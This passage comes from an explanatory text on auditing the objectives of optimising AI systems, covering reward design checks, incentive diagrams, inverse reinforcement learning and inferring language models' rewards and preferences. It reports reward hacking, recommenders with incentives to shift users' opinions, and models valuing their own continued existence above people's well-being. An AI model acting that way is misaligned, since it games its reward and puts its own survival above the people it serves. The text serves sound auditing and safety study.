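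Whether this is a fault depends on why the household wanted low energy use. If it wanted to save money, it may be happy to be paid for a warm room. If it wanted to use less electricity, the bill becomes a misleading proxy when the price is negative, because it then falls as consumption rises.

### Ranking test trajectories

Most people find it hard to score an outcome, but they can often say which of two they prefer. The auditor can therefore write down some possible *trajectories*, or courses of events, rank them using the formula, and separately ask an expert to rank them. For the heating controller, the experts are the people who live in the house. Suppose they rank four possible hours as follows, with electricity at €0.30. In the last hour listed, a lamp warms the sensor.

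| What happens | Room | Sensor | Energy | Cost in the formula | Household's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating to target | 21 °C | 21 °C | 2 kWh | €0.60 | 1 |
| The controller's usual choice | 19.5 °C | 19.5 °C | 0.5 kWh | €0.375 | 2 |
| No heating | 19 °C | 19 °C | 0 | €0.40 | 3 |
| No heating, lamp by the sensor | 17 °C | 21 °C | 0 | €0.00 | 4 |

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a score for comparing two such rankings, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. It adapts a standard statistic, Kendall's tau-b, and also works when people have ranked only some of the trajectories. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives it as

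σ = (*P* − *Q*) / √((*P* + *Q* + *X*₀)(*P* + *Q* + *Y*₀))

where *P* is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and *Q* the number they put in opposite orders. *X*₀ counts pairs tied only under the objective, and *Y*₀ pairs tied only in the human ranking. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

The four hours make six pairs. The formula ranks only one of them as the household does, placing the usual choice above no heating, so σ = (1 − 5)/6 ≈ −0.67. Raising the discomfort weight to 0.30 corrects two pairs and brings the score to 0. The three remaining disagreements all involve the lamp. No weight can correct them because the formula's penalty for that hour is always zero, so the fault is in the data source.

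The score depends heavily on which trajectories the auditor includes. Without the lamp, the new weight would have scored a perfect 1. The coefficient also counts every pair equally, so a trivial reversal lowers it as much as a dangerous one. Other methods calculate the distance between two reward functions directly, but the household has only its preferences, not a second function.

### Reward functions for self-driving cars

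In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 research papers that used reinforcement learning to train driving systems. They studied ten in detail, mostly with help from the papers' authors, and devised eight checks for reward functions. Failing any of the first four means the reward function has a fault, while failing any of the others is a warning.

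| Check | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|
| Does the reward encourage a way of driving rather than an outcome? | 13 of 19 clearly did, and 2 arguably |
| Does it rank trajectories as people would? | 7 of 9 scored a crash above staying parked |
| Does it accept a reasonable level of risk? | None of 9 did |
| Can the system learn to exploit a loophole? | One mild case, no catastrophic ones |
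| Is a desired outcome missing? | No count; passenger comfort is an example |
| Do two terms measure the same thing? | No count; collision and repair costs can overlap |
| Did the designers tune the reward until training went well? | All 8 whose authors described the process |
| Does the paper describe the whole problem? | Only 1 of 10 did so thoroughly |

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Seven reward functions scored the crash higher. One of them, from the driving simulator CARLA, gives one point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 points for total collision damage, so 0.02 mm of progress offsets wrecking the car. On a 1 km route, the crash scores about 501 and staying parked scores 0. The points the crashed car loses for the rest of the route don't affect this comparison,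 because the parked car doesn't earn them either.

The third check applies to the two functions that ranked the parked car higher. It finds the probability *p* of success at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score *G*:

*G*(parked) = *p* × *G*(success) + (1 − *p*) × *G*(crash)

One function for crossing an intersection gives 0.8 for success, −1 for staying put until time runs out, and −10.1 for a crash. Driving and waiting have the same expected score when the probability of a successful crossing is about 0.83, or roughly five successful crossings for every crash. A crossing is about 20 m long, so driving scores higher than waiting as long as the car travels more than 0.11 km per collision.

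The other function, from a system called LeTS-Drive, requires about 1 km of driving per collision. (The paper's appendix lists the function's crash score as −515.71, but the formula printed there yields about −2,342, the value that produces the published result.) Even under this stricter function, a car would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. One of the nine functions was for a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be held to real-world standards.

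Designers have a reason to keep collision penalties low. To require no more than one crash per 100,000 km, the intersection function would need a crash score of about −9 million instead of −10.1. A car that is just learning would crash often, and with a penalty that large it might learn never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but regard it as a problem for the training method. Designers can start from a better driving policy, or begin with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The second option would be safe only if the penalty reached its true value before training ended.

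The first check is for *reward shaping*, the practice of adding rewards for behaviour that usually helps. One reward function penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably. Another kept a racing car near the centre of the track, and its designers acknowledged that this prevented the car from taking the best line. A term for something people want in itself, such as low fuel cost, can also conflict with safety, but if it has the right weight, any trade-off it causes is worth making. That is not assured for a shaping term, because an optimiser can increase it at the expense of everything people care about.

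A term in the objective can be wrong even when it looks like an outcome. For example, a natural measure of progress is the share of the route completed. A taxi that always stops exactly halfway gets the same average score on this measure as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second taxi.

Tuning a reward until the car drives well probably removes the obvious loopholes, which may be why so few appeared. It also fits the reward to one learning algorithm and one set of test conditions, and nobody knows how the result will behave under others. The numerical findings depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, though a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error. They describe research projects from before 2021, so they are weak evidence about cars now on the road.

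To avoid arbitrary weights, Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money. Governments already do this for some risks. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at 11.6 million dollars, a figure based on small reductions in the risk of death.

In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) doubt that mathematics alone can settle such questions. Some values have no common measure, and the people affected have different interests and unequal power, so they need to deliberate about the choice. The two positions are compatible, since an objective in euros can show people exactly what they are being asked to agree to. In a shared house, the person who pays the bill and the person who feels the cold may want different weights, and the auditor cannot calculate whose to use.

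### Tracing how a decision can affect its score

Rankings and exchange rates can miss ways of scoring well that nobody thought to test. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) looks for some of these by drawing a *causal influence diagram*. The diagram has a node for each variable, including the decision and at least one utility, and an arrow wherever one variable directly affects another. Arrows into the decision show what information the component has when it chooses.

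The main example is a recommender that chooses posts to get as many clicks as possible. The posts affect clicks directly, because users click on what interests them, and indirectly, by influencing users' opinions, which affect later clicks. The designers want the recommender to suit users' interests, not to make their opinions more extreme so that their clicks are easier to predict.

Everitt and colleagues say that a component has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable *X* if influencing *X* is a means of changing its utility. To test for this, they imagine that a different decision *d* changes *X* while everything else that depends directly on the decision stays as it was. The incentive exists if, under every optimal policy, some *d* would change the expected utility:

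E[*U* with *X* as *d* would make it | what is known] ≠ E[*U* | what is known]

Auditors rarely have the numbers needed to calculate this. Everitt and colleagues prove that the diagram alone is enough to tell whether such an incentive is possible. It is possible exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through *X* to a utility. In the recommender, one chain runs from posts through opinions to clicks, so the recommender may have an incentive to change people's opinions.

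The chain must start at the decision to exclude changes that would benefit the recommender but that it can't make, such as users having held different opinions to begin with. An earlier definition counted such cases as incentives. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that, by that definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it has no way of doing so.

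As a remedy, Everitt and colleagues propose the design from the previous section, which rewards the recommender for predicted clicks rather than real ones. This breaks the chain only if the model predicts what the user would have clicked on before seeing the earlier posts. They suggest training the model to predict clicks on each post as if that post were shown on its own. The problem that Kenton and colleagues identified arises when developers fit the model to ordinary past clicks instead.

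The diagram can also show which facts a decision will depend on. In another of Everitt and colleagues' examples, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the grade. An accurate predictor therefore has an incentive to respond to race, even though race is not one of its inputs. Removing the school from the inputs removes that incentive, but presumably makes the predictions less accurate.

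In the heating controller, the chain from energy to cost runs through the room temperature and then the sensor, as it should. Suppose an installer later lets the controller operate each radiator separately, and one radiator is directly under the sensor. A new chain then runs from the choice of radiator to the sensor, bypassing the rest of the house. The auditor should look for chains like this, which reach the score without passing through the intended outcome.

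Finding a chain doesn't show that the incentive exists with the system's actual numbers, or how strong it is. The absence of a chain is more informative, but it doesn't rule out harmful side effects. A recommender with no incentive to change opinions might still polarise its users because the posts they like are polarising. The result also assumes that the diagram is correct, and an auditor who overlooks an arrow may declare a dangerous design safe. It also covers only a single decision by a component that chooses optimally. Carey and colleagues say that incentives predict behaviour only imperfectly, and a trained component may be pursuing something other than the utility in the diagram.

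### Starting from unsafe actions

*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) works backwards from the harm. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed it for systems such as aircraft and chemical plants. Dobbe and colleagues quote Leveson and Joel Moses's view that safety emerges from the interactions between a system's components. Accidents happen when the controls on those components and interactions are inadequate, which is possible even if every component works as specified.

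The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. For the heating system, a loss might be illness and a hazard might be a room below 16 °C. The analyst then draws the control structure, showing which parts give instructions to which others and what feedback they get back. The structure includes people and outside organisations, such as the household member who turns the dial and the supplier that sends the prices.

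The analyst then considers four ways each control action could be unsafe. The controller might fail to take the action when it is needed, take it when it does harm, take it at the wrong time, or stop it too early or too late. In the last step, the analyst works out how each of these could happen. An auditor of an objective can also ask at this point whether the objective could make the unsafe action the best choice.

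| Unsafe action | Could the formula make it the cheapest choice? |
|---|---|
| No heating when the room is at 16 °C | Yes, at €1.00 per kWh or more |
| Full heating when the room is already at 21 °C | Yes, at −€0.40 or less |
| No extra heating before a planned power cut | Yes, because only the current hour counts |
| Heating every hour while the sensor is stuck at 18 °C | Yes, 1.5 kWh each hour at €0.30 |

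The first three need changes to the objective or limits on the controller. The last needs a better sensor or a check for readings that don't respond to heating, because the formula would be reasonable if the reading were accurate. Other unsafe actions don't come from the objective. For example, at €0.30, the formula gives a cost of €1.00 for fully heating a room at 21 °C and zero for not heating it. If the heater runs anyway, the auditor should look for a fault in the software or the wiring.

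Including the supplier in the control structure reveals another danger. If the supplier misplaces a decimal point and sends a price of €3.00, the controller will buy no heat until the sensor reads below 6 °C, even though the formula, the sensor and the heater are all working as specified.

STPA depends on the analyst's knowledge of the system and doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is. But unlike ranking trajectories, it gives the analyst a systematic way to find bad cases to test.

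### Several optimisers in one system

A system with several optimisers can perform badly even if each objective looks sensible by itself. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, who studied this problem at NASA, distinguish each component's *private utility* from the *world utility*, which scores the whole system. They call a system *factored* if no component, acting alone, can raise its private utility while lowering the world utility.

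Wolpert (2003), in *Theory of Collective Intelligence*, gives a precise version. Let *g* be a component's private utility and *G* the world utility. For any two situations *z*′ and *z*″ that differ only in what that component does,

sign[*g*(*z*′) − *g*(*z*″)] = sign[*G*(*z*′) − *G*(*z*″)]

The sizes of the gains may differ, but each component must rank its own options in the same order as the whole system would.

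Suppose two flats each have a copy of the heating controller, both rooms start at 18 °C, and electricity costs €0.30 per kWh. The building pays an extra €1.00 for any hour in which the flats together use more than 2 kWh. If each controller buys 1 kWh, each flat's cost is €0.70 and the building pays nothing extra. If either one buys 1.5 kWh instead, its flat's cost falls by 2.5 cents to €0.675, but the building pays the extra €1.00, so the system is not factored. An auditor who checked each controller separately would miss this, because the charge depends on the flats' combined use.

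Splitting the charge equally would solve the problem here, but not in general. If the charge were only 4 cents, a controller that bought the extra half kWh would save 2.5 cents and pay 2 cents, so it would buy the electricity even though the building as a whole would lose 1.5 cents.

The simplest factored design, called a *team game*, gives every component the world utility. In a large system, however, a component may be unable to detect its own effect on a total that depends on thousands of others. Wolpert and Tumer's alternative is the *Wonderful Life Utility*, which is the world utility minus what it would have been with that component's action fixed at some default. In the flats, a controller's cost would be the building's total cost minus what that total would have been if the controller had bought nothing. The subtracted amount doesn't depend on what the controller does, so subtracting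 it doesn't change how the controller's options rank. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* notes that this holds whatever default the designer picks. Wolpert reports that, in many experiments, private utilities of this kind have produced world utilities up to orders of magnitude better than team games.

A weaker condition, that any change benefiting every component must also benefit the whole, is not enough. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* warns that some systems meet this condition and still move quickly to the worst possible world utility. The condition does not cover changes that help one component and hurt another, and a series of those can leave every component worse off.

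*Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence* applies these ideas to a traffic problem in which opening a new road can lengthen everyone's journey, because each driver chooses the route that is quickest for them.

Wolpert notes that a factored system can settle in a state where no component can improve the world utility by acting alone, even though several could improve it by changing together. The factoredness condition also takes the world utility as given, so the auditor has to review that objective like any other.

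### What the EU AI Act requires developers to document

An auditor can review an objective in writing only if someone has recorded it, and the EU AI Act will require such a record for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Annex IV of the Act (the European Commission's *Annex 4*) lists what the technical documentation must contain. Point 2(b) includes "what the system is designed to optimise for" and the relevance of the different parameters. Developers must also explain their main design choices, the reasons and assumptions behind them, and any trade-offs they made to meet the Act's technical requirements.

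The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed these duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", National Law Review, July 2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists as high-risk in themselves, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The later date applies to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

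Point 2(b) leaves the level of detail largely to the developer. The developer of a recommender could arguably answer just "clicks", or could provide a full table of terms, weights and data sources. An auditor could calculate exchange rates only from the table. Developers must keep the documentation for the authorities but need not publish it, so an outside auditor may have to ask for it. Even complete documentation would cover only the written objective, not the one the optimiser pursues.

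## Inferring an objective from behaviour

An auditor can infer a component's objective from the choices it makes. This is called *inverse reinforcement learning* because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and produces behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) sets out the problem of finding a reward that would explain observed behaviour.

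The auditor needs a record of the component's choices, an account of what each available action leads to, and a *behaviour model*, which is an assumption about how the component's choices depend on its objective. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists the three most common behaviour models. The simplest assumes that the component always chooses optimally. *Boltzmann rationality* assumes that it chooses better options more often, as in the formula behind MEG. *Causal entropy maximisation* applies a similar idea to whole sequences of decisions.

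Suppose the auditor of the heating controller knows the cost formula except for the weight on discomfort, and assumes that the controller chooses optimally. The log shows that the controller stops heating at 19.5 °C, 1.5 °C below target, when electricity costs €0.30. Dividing the price by twice the shortfall gives a weight of 0.30 / (2 × 1.5) = 0.10, which matches the engineer's figure. The auditor can infer the weight from this behaviour only because they already know the rest of the formula.

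### What a log at one price leaves open

Suppose the auditor doesn't know the form of the objective either, and has a log from a winter in which the price never changed. At least three objectives explain the log. The controller may be trading off discomfort against the bill, or discomfort against energy use, with each kWh counting the same whatever it costs. Or it may only be minimising the difference between the sensor reading and 19.5 °C, regardless of the bill or energy use.

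At €0.30 per kWh, all three candidate objectives lead to the same choices. The controller heats the room to 19.5 °C if it can, runs at full power if the room starts below 17.5 °C, and stays off if the room is already warm enough. Observing ten more winters at the same price would not distinguish them. The auditor has to change something, input the change to the controller, and see at what temperature it now stops heating.

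| Objective | As logged | Price rises to €0.40 | Heater output halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low bill and little discomfort | 19.5 °C | 19.0 °C | 18.0 °C |
| Low energy use and little discomfort | 19.5 °C | 19.5 °C | 18.0 °C |
| Sensor at 19.5 °C | 19.5 °C | 19.5 °C | 19.5 °C |

The difference would matter to the household once the supplier introduced hourly prices, because a controller that counts energy would buy as much at the most expensive hour as at the cheapest.

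### The set of objectives that fit

Ng and Russell worked out exactly which rewards fit a given policy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the result for a world with a finite number of states. A policy π is optimal for a reward *R* if and only if, for every action *a*,

(*P*_π − *P*_a)(*I* − γ*P*_π)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0

Here *R* lists the reward for each state, and *I* is the identity matrix. *P*_π holds the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, and *P*_a holds the corresponding probabilities for an agent that always takes action *a*. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expression (*I* − γ*P*_π)⁻¹*R* gives the value of each state, which is the total discounted reward the policy collects from that state on. The inequality means that, in every state, the policy's action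 leads to states whose average value is at least as high as under any other action.

The condition is linear in *R*, so each observed choice rules out part of the space of possible rewards. Every remaining reward explains the behaviour perfectly. These always include a reward of zero everywhere, because an agent indifferent to everything might behave in any way.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless because it concerns only the units of the reward, such as cents or euros. Amin and Singh call this *representational* unidentifiability. They call the ambiguity *experimental* when two rewards lead to the same behaviour in the observed environment but would lead to different behaviour in another. The ambiguity between money and energy in the heating log is experimental.

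Much early work dealt with the ambiguity by using a rule of thumb to choose one reward from the region. One such rule prefers the reward under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin. This may be good enough for imitation. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a learner can do nearly as well as an expert, judged by the expert's own reward, without recovering that reward. Successful imitation is therefore not evidence that an auditor has inferred the right objective.

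### Designing the environments

Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can design the agent's environments can remove all the experimental ambiguity. Their method begins with a knockout contest between states. For each pair, the observer gives the agent one action that keeps it in its current state and another that moves it to the other state. An agent that stays must value its current state at least as much as the alternative. A single environment can test many pairs at once, so each round halves the number of candidates for the agent's favourite state. A second contest finds its least favourite.

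For every other state, the observer then lets the agent choose between remaining there and taking a gamble that puts it in the worst state with probability α and in the best state with probability 1 − α. If the worst state counts as 0 and the best as 1, the gamble is worth 1 − α. The observer adjusts α until the agent is indifferent. An agent indifferent at α = 0.3, for example, must give the state a reward of 0.7. With *d* states and a tolerated error of ε, the number of environments needed grows only as log(*d*/ε). For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 20 are enough.

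Amin and Singh admit that nobody has this much control over an agent's surroundings, so they also tested an observer who could only put up walls in a 10 × 10 grid. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. An observer who used a single maze misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5, even with the best maze and settings tried. After 25 mazes, each chosen to eliminate as many candidate rewards as possible, the largest error averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for randomly generated mazes.

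*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that when an agent's choices are partly random, an observer can recover its reward up to a constant by watching it in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors. The randomness helps because how often the agent picks an option shows how strongly it prefers that option. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) develops the idea for observers who choose each environment in turn as they learn from an expert.

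Amin and Singh's guarantee also requires the agent to keep the same reward and behave optimally in every environment. A frozen policy would often fail this requirement, and the observer would interpret its mistakes as preferences. The method suits components that receive a description of their surroundings and solve each problem afresh, as the heating controller does.

### Separating goals from mistakes

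An auditor cannot determine from behaviour alone which behaviour model to use. Suppose the auditor has tried every price and every heater, and knows exactly how the controller responds. Three explanations would still fit all the behaviour the auditor could observe. The controller may be minimising its cost formula perfectly. It may have the objective of maximising the cost, but be so incompetent that it always picks the lowest. Or it may have no objective and follow a fixed rule that reproduces the formula's choices.

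Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that choosing the simplest account of an agent's behaviour isn't enough to identify its objective. The account in which the controller has the opposite objective and always chooses the worst action for it differs from the sensible account by only two minus signs, one in the objective and one in the choice rule. The account with no objective is arguably simpler than both. An auditor needs some further assumption to exclude these two alternatives.

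The assumption that behaviour always follows from an objective is easy to defend for a heating controller, because the auditor knows how engineers build such things. It is harder to defend for people, whose behaviour an auditor might study to find out what they want from the system. Someone who leaves the heating on overnight may like a warm bedroom or may keep forgetting to turn it off. An auditor who assumes that people always act on their preferences will mistake the forgetfulness for a preference for warmth.

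*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the standard models of behaviour as wrong in most applications. Skalse and Abate find that even a very mild error in the model can produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

Suppose someone controls a heater by hand at €0.30 per kWh and wants to stop at 20.9 °C, 0.1 °C below their ideal. By the heating formula, their weight on discomfort is 0.30 / (2 × 0.1) = 1.50. Their thermometer reads 0.1 °C too high, so they stop at 20.8 °C, and an auditor who assumes perfect choices infers a weight of 0.75, half the true figure. If the price rose to €3.00, the auditor would expect the person to accept a shortfall of 2 °C, but they would aim for a shortfall of only 1 °C. If the thermometer had read 0.1 °C too low instead, the person would have stopped at exactly 21 °C, and no finite weight would explain that choice.

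### Predicting choices in new conditions

Knowing the objective may not be enough to predict behaviour, because a choice also depends on what the agent expects its actions to do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study an agent that acts on a *world model*, an internal account of what causes what. They assume the agent is right about the effects of its decisions in the environment where people have observed it, and ask what observers can conclude about its decisions in other environments.

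In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments to maximise recovery. There are five equally common types of patient, and two of them have a particular blood pressure reading. Among patients with that reading, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. A hospital then considers using the AI for patients who take a second drug that gives everyone this reading. Nobody has seen how the other three types respond to either treatment in that state.

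Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit the existing data equally well. In one, treatment 1 would work for 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 would work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. An observer who knows that the AI wants patients to recover still can't tell which treatment it will choose.

For this example, the observer can be sure that the AI will prefer treatment *d* to treatment *d*′ only if

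*P*_d(reading, recovery) + *P*_d′(reading, no recovery) > 1

Both probabilities come from the original data, and each covers patients who had the reading and the stated result. The condition allows for the worst case, in which *d* fails for everyone whose response is unknown and *d*′ works for all of them. The sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 in favour of treatment 1 and 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 in favour of treatment 0, so the observer can't rule out either. Even if one treatment always worked and the other never did, more than half of the original patients would need to have had the reading for the sum to exceed 1.

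Observing an AI in several environments narrows the range of ways it might behave. But if the AI learns only that something has changed, not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision. Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer can never tell from behaviour whether an agent regards its decisions as fair, in the sense that it expects the result would have been the same if the person had belonged to a different group.

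The main results assume that observers know the objective. Bellot and colleagues relax this assumption by supposing that the AI has learned its own notion of recovery, which is satisfied at least 90% of the time when the real marker shows recovery. The lower limit on the AI's preference for treatment 1 then falls from −0.40 to −0.64, where a limit of −1 would be uninformative.

These limits cover every world model that fits the data, including far-fetched ones. An auditor who can justify some assumption about what causes what can often predict more. For example, medical knowledge might rule out one of the two models above.

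### A range of objectives for a language model

If several objectives fit, the auditor can report how plausible each one is instead of choosing one. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) do this for language models in *The Alignment Auditor*. They took small open models and trained a copy of each to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to infer that reward from the models' outputs. For each of many prompts, they collected a short continuation *o*⁺ from the trained copy and another, *o*⁻, from the original.

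They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the text:

*R*_θ(*o*) = θ · φ(*o*)

The features φ(*o*) are averages of a language model's internal states as it processes the text, and θ contains one weight for each feature. The *prior*, the distribution assumed for the weights before any data, is normal and centred on zero. It has the same spread for every weight, so no feature starts out more important than another.

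The behaviour model is the *Bradley–Terry* model, a standard way of turning scores into preferences. The probability that the trained copy prefers its own continuation is

*P*(*o*⁺ preferred to *o*⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × [*R*_θ(*o*⁺) − *R*_θ(*o*⁻)]))

where α is a fixed constant that sets how decisive the preferences are. If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If α times the difference is 2, it is 88%. Combining the prior with these probabilities gives a *posterior*, the distribution of the weights after seeing the data. The exact posterior is too hard to calculate, so Bou and colleagues approximate it with a normal distribution in which the weights are independent.

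Bou and colleagues split the pairs into five rounds and use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. They measure the remaining ambiguity by the logarithm of the determinant of the covariance matrix. If the weights are independent, this is the sum of the logarithms of their variances, and it falls by 0.69 whenever the variance of one weight halves. For Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, it was −196 after a single-round analysis and −897 after five rounds. The difference is equivalent to about a thousand such halvings, spread over all the weights. Accuracy at picking the trained copy's continuation barely changed, at 76.0% for the single round and 75.2% for five. They conclude that the rounds reduced the ambiguity rather than just improving the fit.

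The log-determinant can exaggerate this progress. If two features always rise and fall together, the data determine the sum of their weights but not how the sum divides between them. An approximation that treats the weights as independent cannot represent this, so it gives a small variance for each weight even though the division is as uncertain as before. Exact Bayesian updating would also give the same posterior whether the same data arrived in one batch or five, so the large gap between one round and five must come from extra data or from the approximation.

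Bou and colleagues next tested whether an auditor could use the method to detect inputs where the inferred reward is unreliable. They inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and checked which signals could separate the resulting continuations from ordinary ones. They scored each signal by its AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

| Signal | AUC |
|---|---|
| Toxicity score of the output | 0.55–0.58 |
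| Average inferred reward | 0.63–0.71 |
| Uncertainty about the inferred reward | 0.86–0.88 |

The uncertainty also correlated at 0.989 with the distance between a text's features and the training data. Much of that correlation is built into the method, because when a reward is a weighted sum of standardised features, its variance grows as the features move away from their average. The uncertainty is still useful for flagging unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't show whether the inferred objective relies on an irrelevant feature.

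In the last test, Bou and colleagues retrained the original model with the inferred reward. With rewards from the second round onwards, toxicity fell about as much as it had with the real classifier. The reward from the first round led to reward hacking, in which the model avoided toxic words by producing meaningless fragments, such as "Edit. And", that scored well. This failure is good evidence that an inferred reward can predict past choices reasonably well and still be unsafe to optimise. The successes are weaker evidence that the later rewards are correct, because Abbeel and Ng showed that a learner can match an expert's performance without recovering the expert's reward.

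Toxicity is a fairly easy objective to infer because single words often reveal it and a classifier can provide correct labels to check against. It was easier still to infer from larger models. The AUC for recognising toxic texts rose from 0.83 for Llama-3.2-1B to 0.92 for a model with 8 billion parameters. When Bou and colleagues applied the method to helpfulness, pairwise accuracy was 72.5% for the smaller model and 72.9% for the larger. They acknowledge that a linear reward is too restrictive for complex behaviour. For example, it could not represent "be polite unless the user mentions a competitor" unless one of the network's features already captured that combination.

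The method also detects only what changed between two models. If the original model and the trained copy both pursue the same objective, their continuations will not differ in that respect, and the analysis will miss it.

### Objectives in plain language

A reader can learn very little from a list of weights on internal features. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) describes Obj-Disco, a system that produces a short list of weighted objectives in ordinary English. Obj-Disco requires the training reward signal and a series of *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved during training. An outside auditor would need the developer's cooperation to get either.

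Obj-Disco builds its list one objective at a time:

1. It finds prompts where the current list does worst at explaining the reward.
2. It shows another language model how the answers to those prompts changed during training, and asks that model to describe the trend.
3. It scores the answers on each suggested objective and keeps the suggestion that most improves the explanation of the reward.
4. It adds the objective to the list only if several language models, given just the description, assign similar scores, and if the average score follows a simple curve over the course of training.

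Chen and colleagues tested a list by training a new model on it and comparing how much of the real reward that model earned with how much a model trained on the real reward earned. The new model earned over 90% as much in every setting. Some settings used rewards the researchers had built from three known objectives, and others used publicly available reward models.

Obj-Disco was then applied to a reward model intended to promote helpfulness. In one run, the objectives it listed included more specific advice (weight 0.35), longer answers (0.27), and greater permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts (0.08). Obj-Disco found an objective that a language-model judge considered misaligned in 58.8% of 34 runs. A method that proposed a batch of objectives and then filtered them did so in 20.6%, and asking a language model for a list did so in none. Checking a list of 15 objectives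 written in advance found one in 44.1%, which suggests that a good checklist is a reasonable fallback.

The permissiveness finding also shows a weakness in the 90% figure. An objective with a weight of 0.08 has little effect on the total reward, so a list that omitted it might score almost as well. An auditor should therefore run the search several times and read all the lists, because a single run would have missed the problem about four times in ten.

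Evidence from human participants was positive but modest. Participants picked the objective that matched a set of example answers from four options 39.9% of the time, compared with 25.5% when the examples were chosen at random. Another group judged which of four models gave answers most like those of the original trained model. They chose the model trained on Obj-Disco's list 35.6% of the time and the next most popular model 27.1% of the time.

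Obj-Disco uses the model's answers as evidence to explain the reward signal. This helps when the written objective is a trained reward model that nobody can read. The method does not show that the finished model pursues the listed objectives in conditions unlike training.

### Asking a model what it prefers

A language model can also answer questions about outcomes it cannot bring about. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, fits a *utility function* to a model's choices between pairs of outcomes. The function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. It can fit well only if the choices are reasonably consistent. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of numbers can reproduce all three choices.

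*AI Safety Newsletter #48*, in which the Center for AI Safety describes its own study, reports that models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, made more consistent choices. Some models valued the lives of people in certain countries above those in others, and some valued their own continued existence above the well-being of certain people. The researchers also reduced a model's political bias by changing its preferences to match those of a citizens' assembly.

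The newsletter presents these results as evidence that models optimise for values they have learned, but consistent choices are not enough to establish this. More capable models answer most questions more consistently, so part of the trend may reflect general competence. A consistent ranking of countries could also come from patterns in the training text without influencing how the model acts.

The stability of the choices matters too, because a model that must pick one of two answers will do so even if it has no stable preference. A model that always picks the first option will seem to have strong preferences if a researcher asks each question in only one order, and will seem indifferent if the researcher asks in both orders and averages the results. Both descriptions are wrong, and the fitted utilities would not reveal the mistake. Wording raises the same problem, because if the choices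 vary with it, a utility function fitted to them describes an average over the researcher's phrasings.

An auditor can test whether a model's stated preferences are stable by swapping the order of the options, rewording the question and allowing "no preference" as an answer, then reporting how often the choice stays the same. The auditor should still compare stable choices with the model's actions. If a language model ran a building's heating, the auditor could ask how much colder it would let the rooms get to save a euro, then raise the price of heat and see how much it bought.

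## Looking inside a trained component for its objective

Several objectives can fit the same behaviour, and a language model's stated preferences may not match its actions. An auditor with white-box access can also look for evidence in the numbers that a trained component computes on the way to an output. These may represent the goal, such as the location of a target, or a plan for reaching it. They may also include a signal that becomes active whenever the objective is at stake.

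A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. For each token, each layer produces a list of numbers called *activations*, with thousands of entries in the models discussed here. Nobody chose what these numbers should mean, so the auditor needs tools to interpret them.

### Reading activations

A *probe* is a small model that predicts some property from the activations. Suppose a trained neural network has replaced the heating controller. The auditor runs it through thousands of simulated hours with different electricity prices, records its activations *h*, and chooses weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

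price ≈ *w* · *h* + *b*

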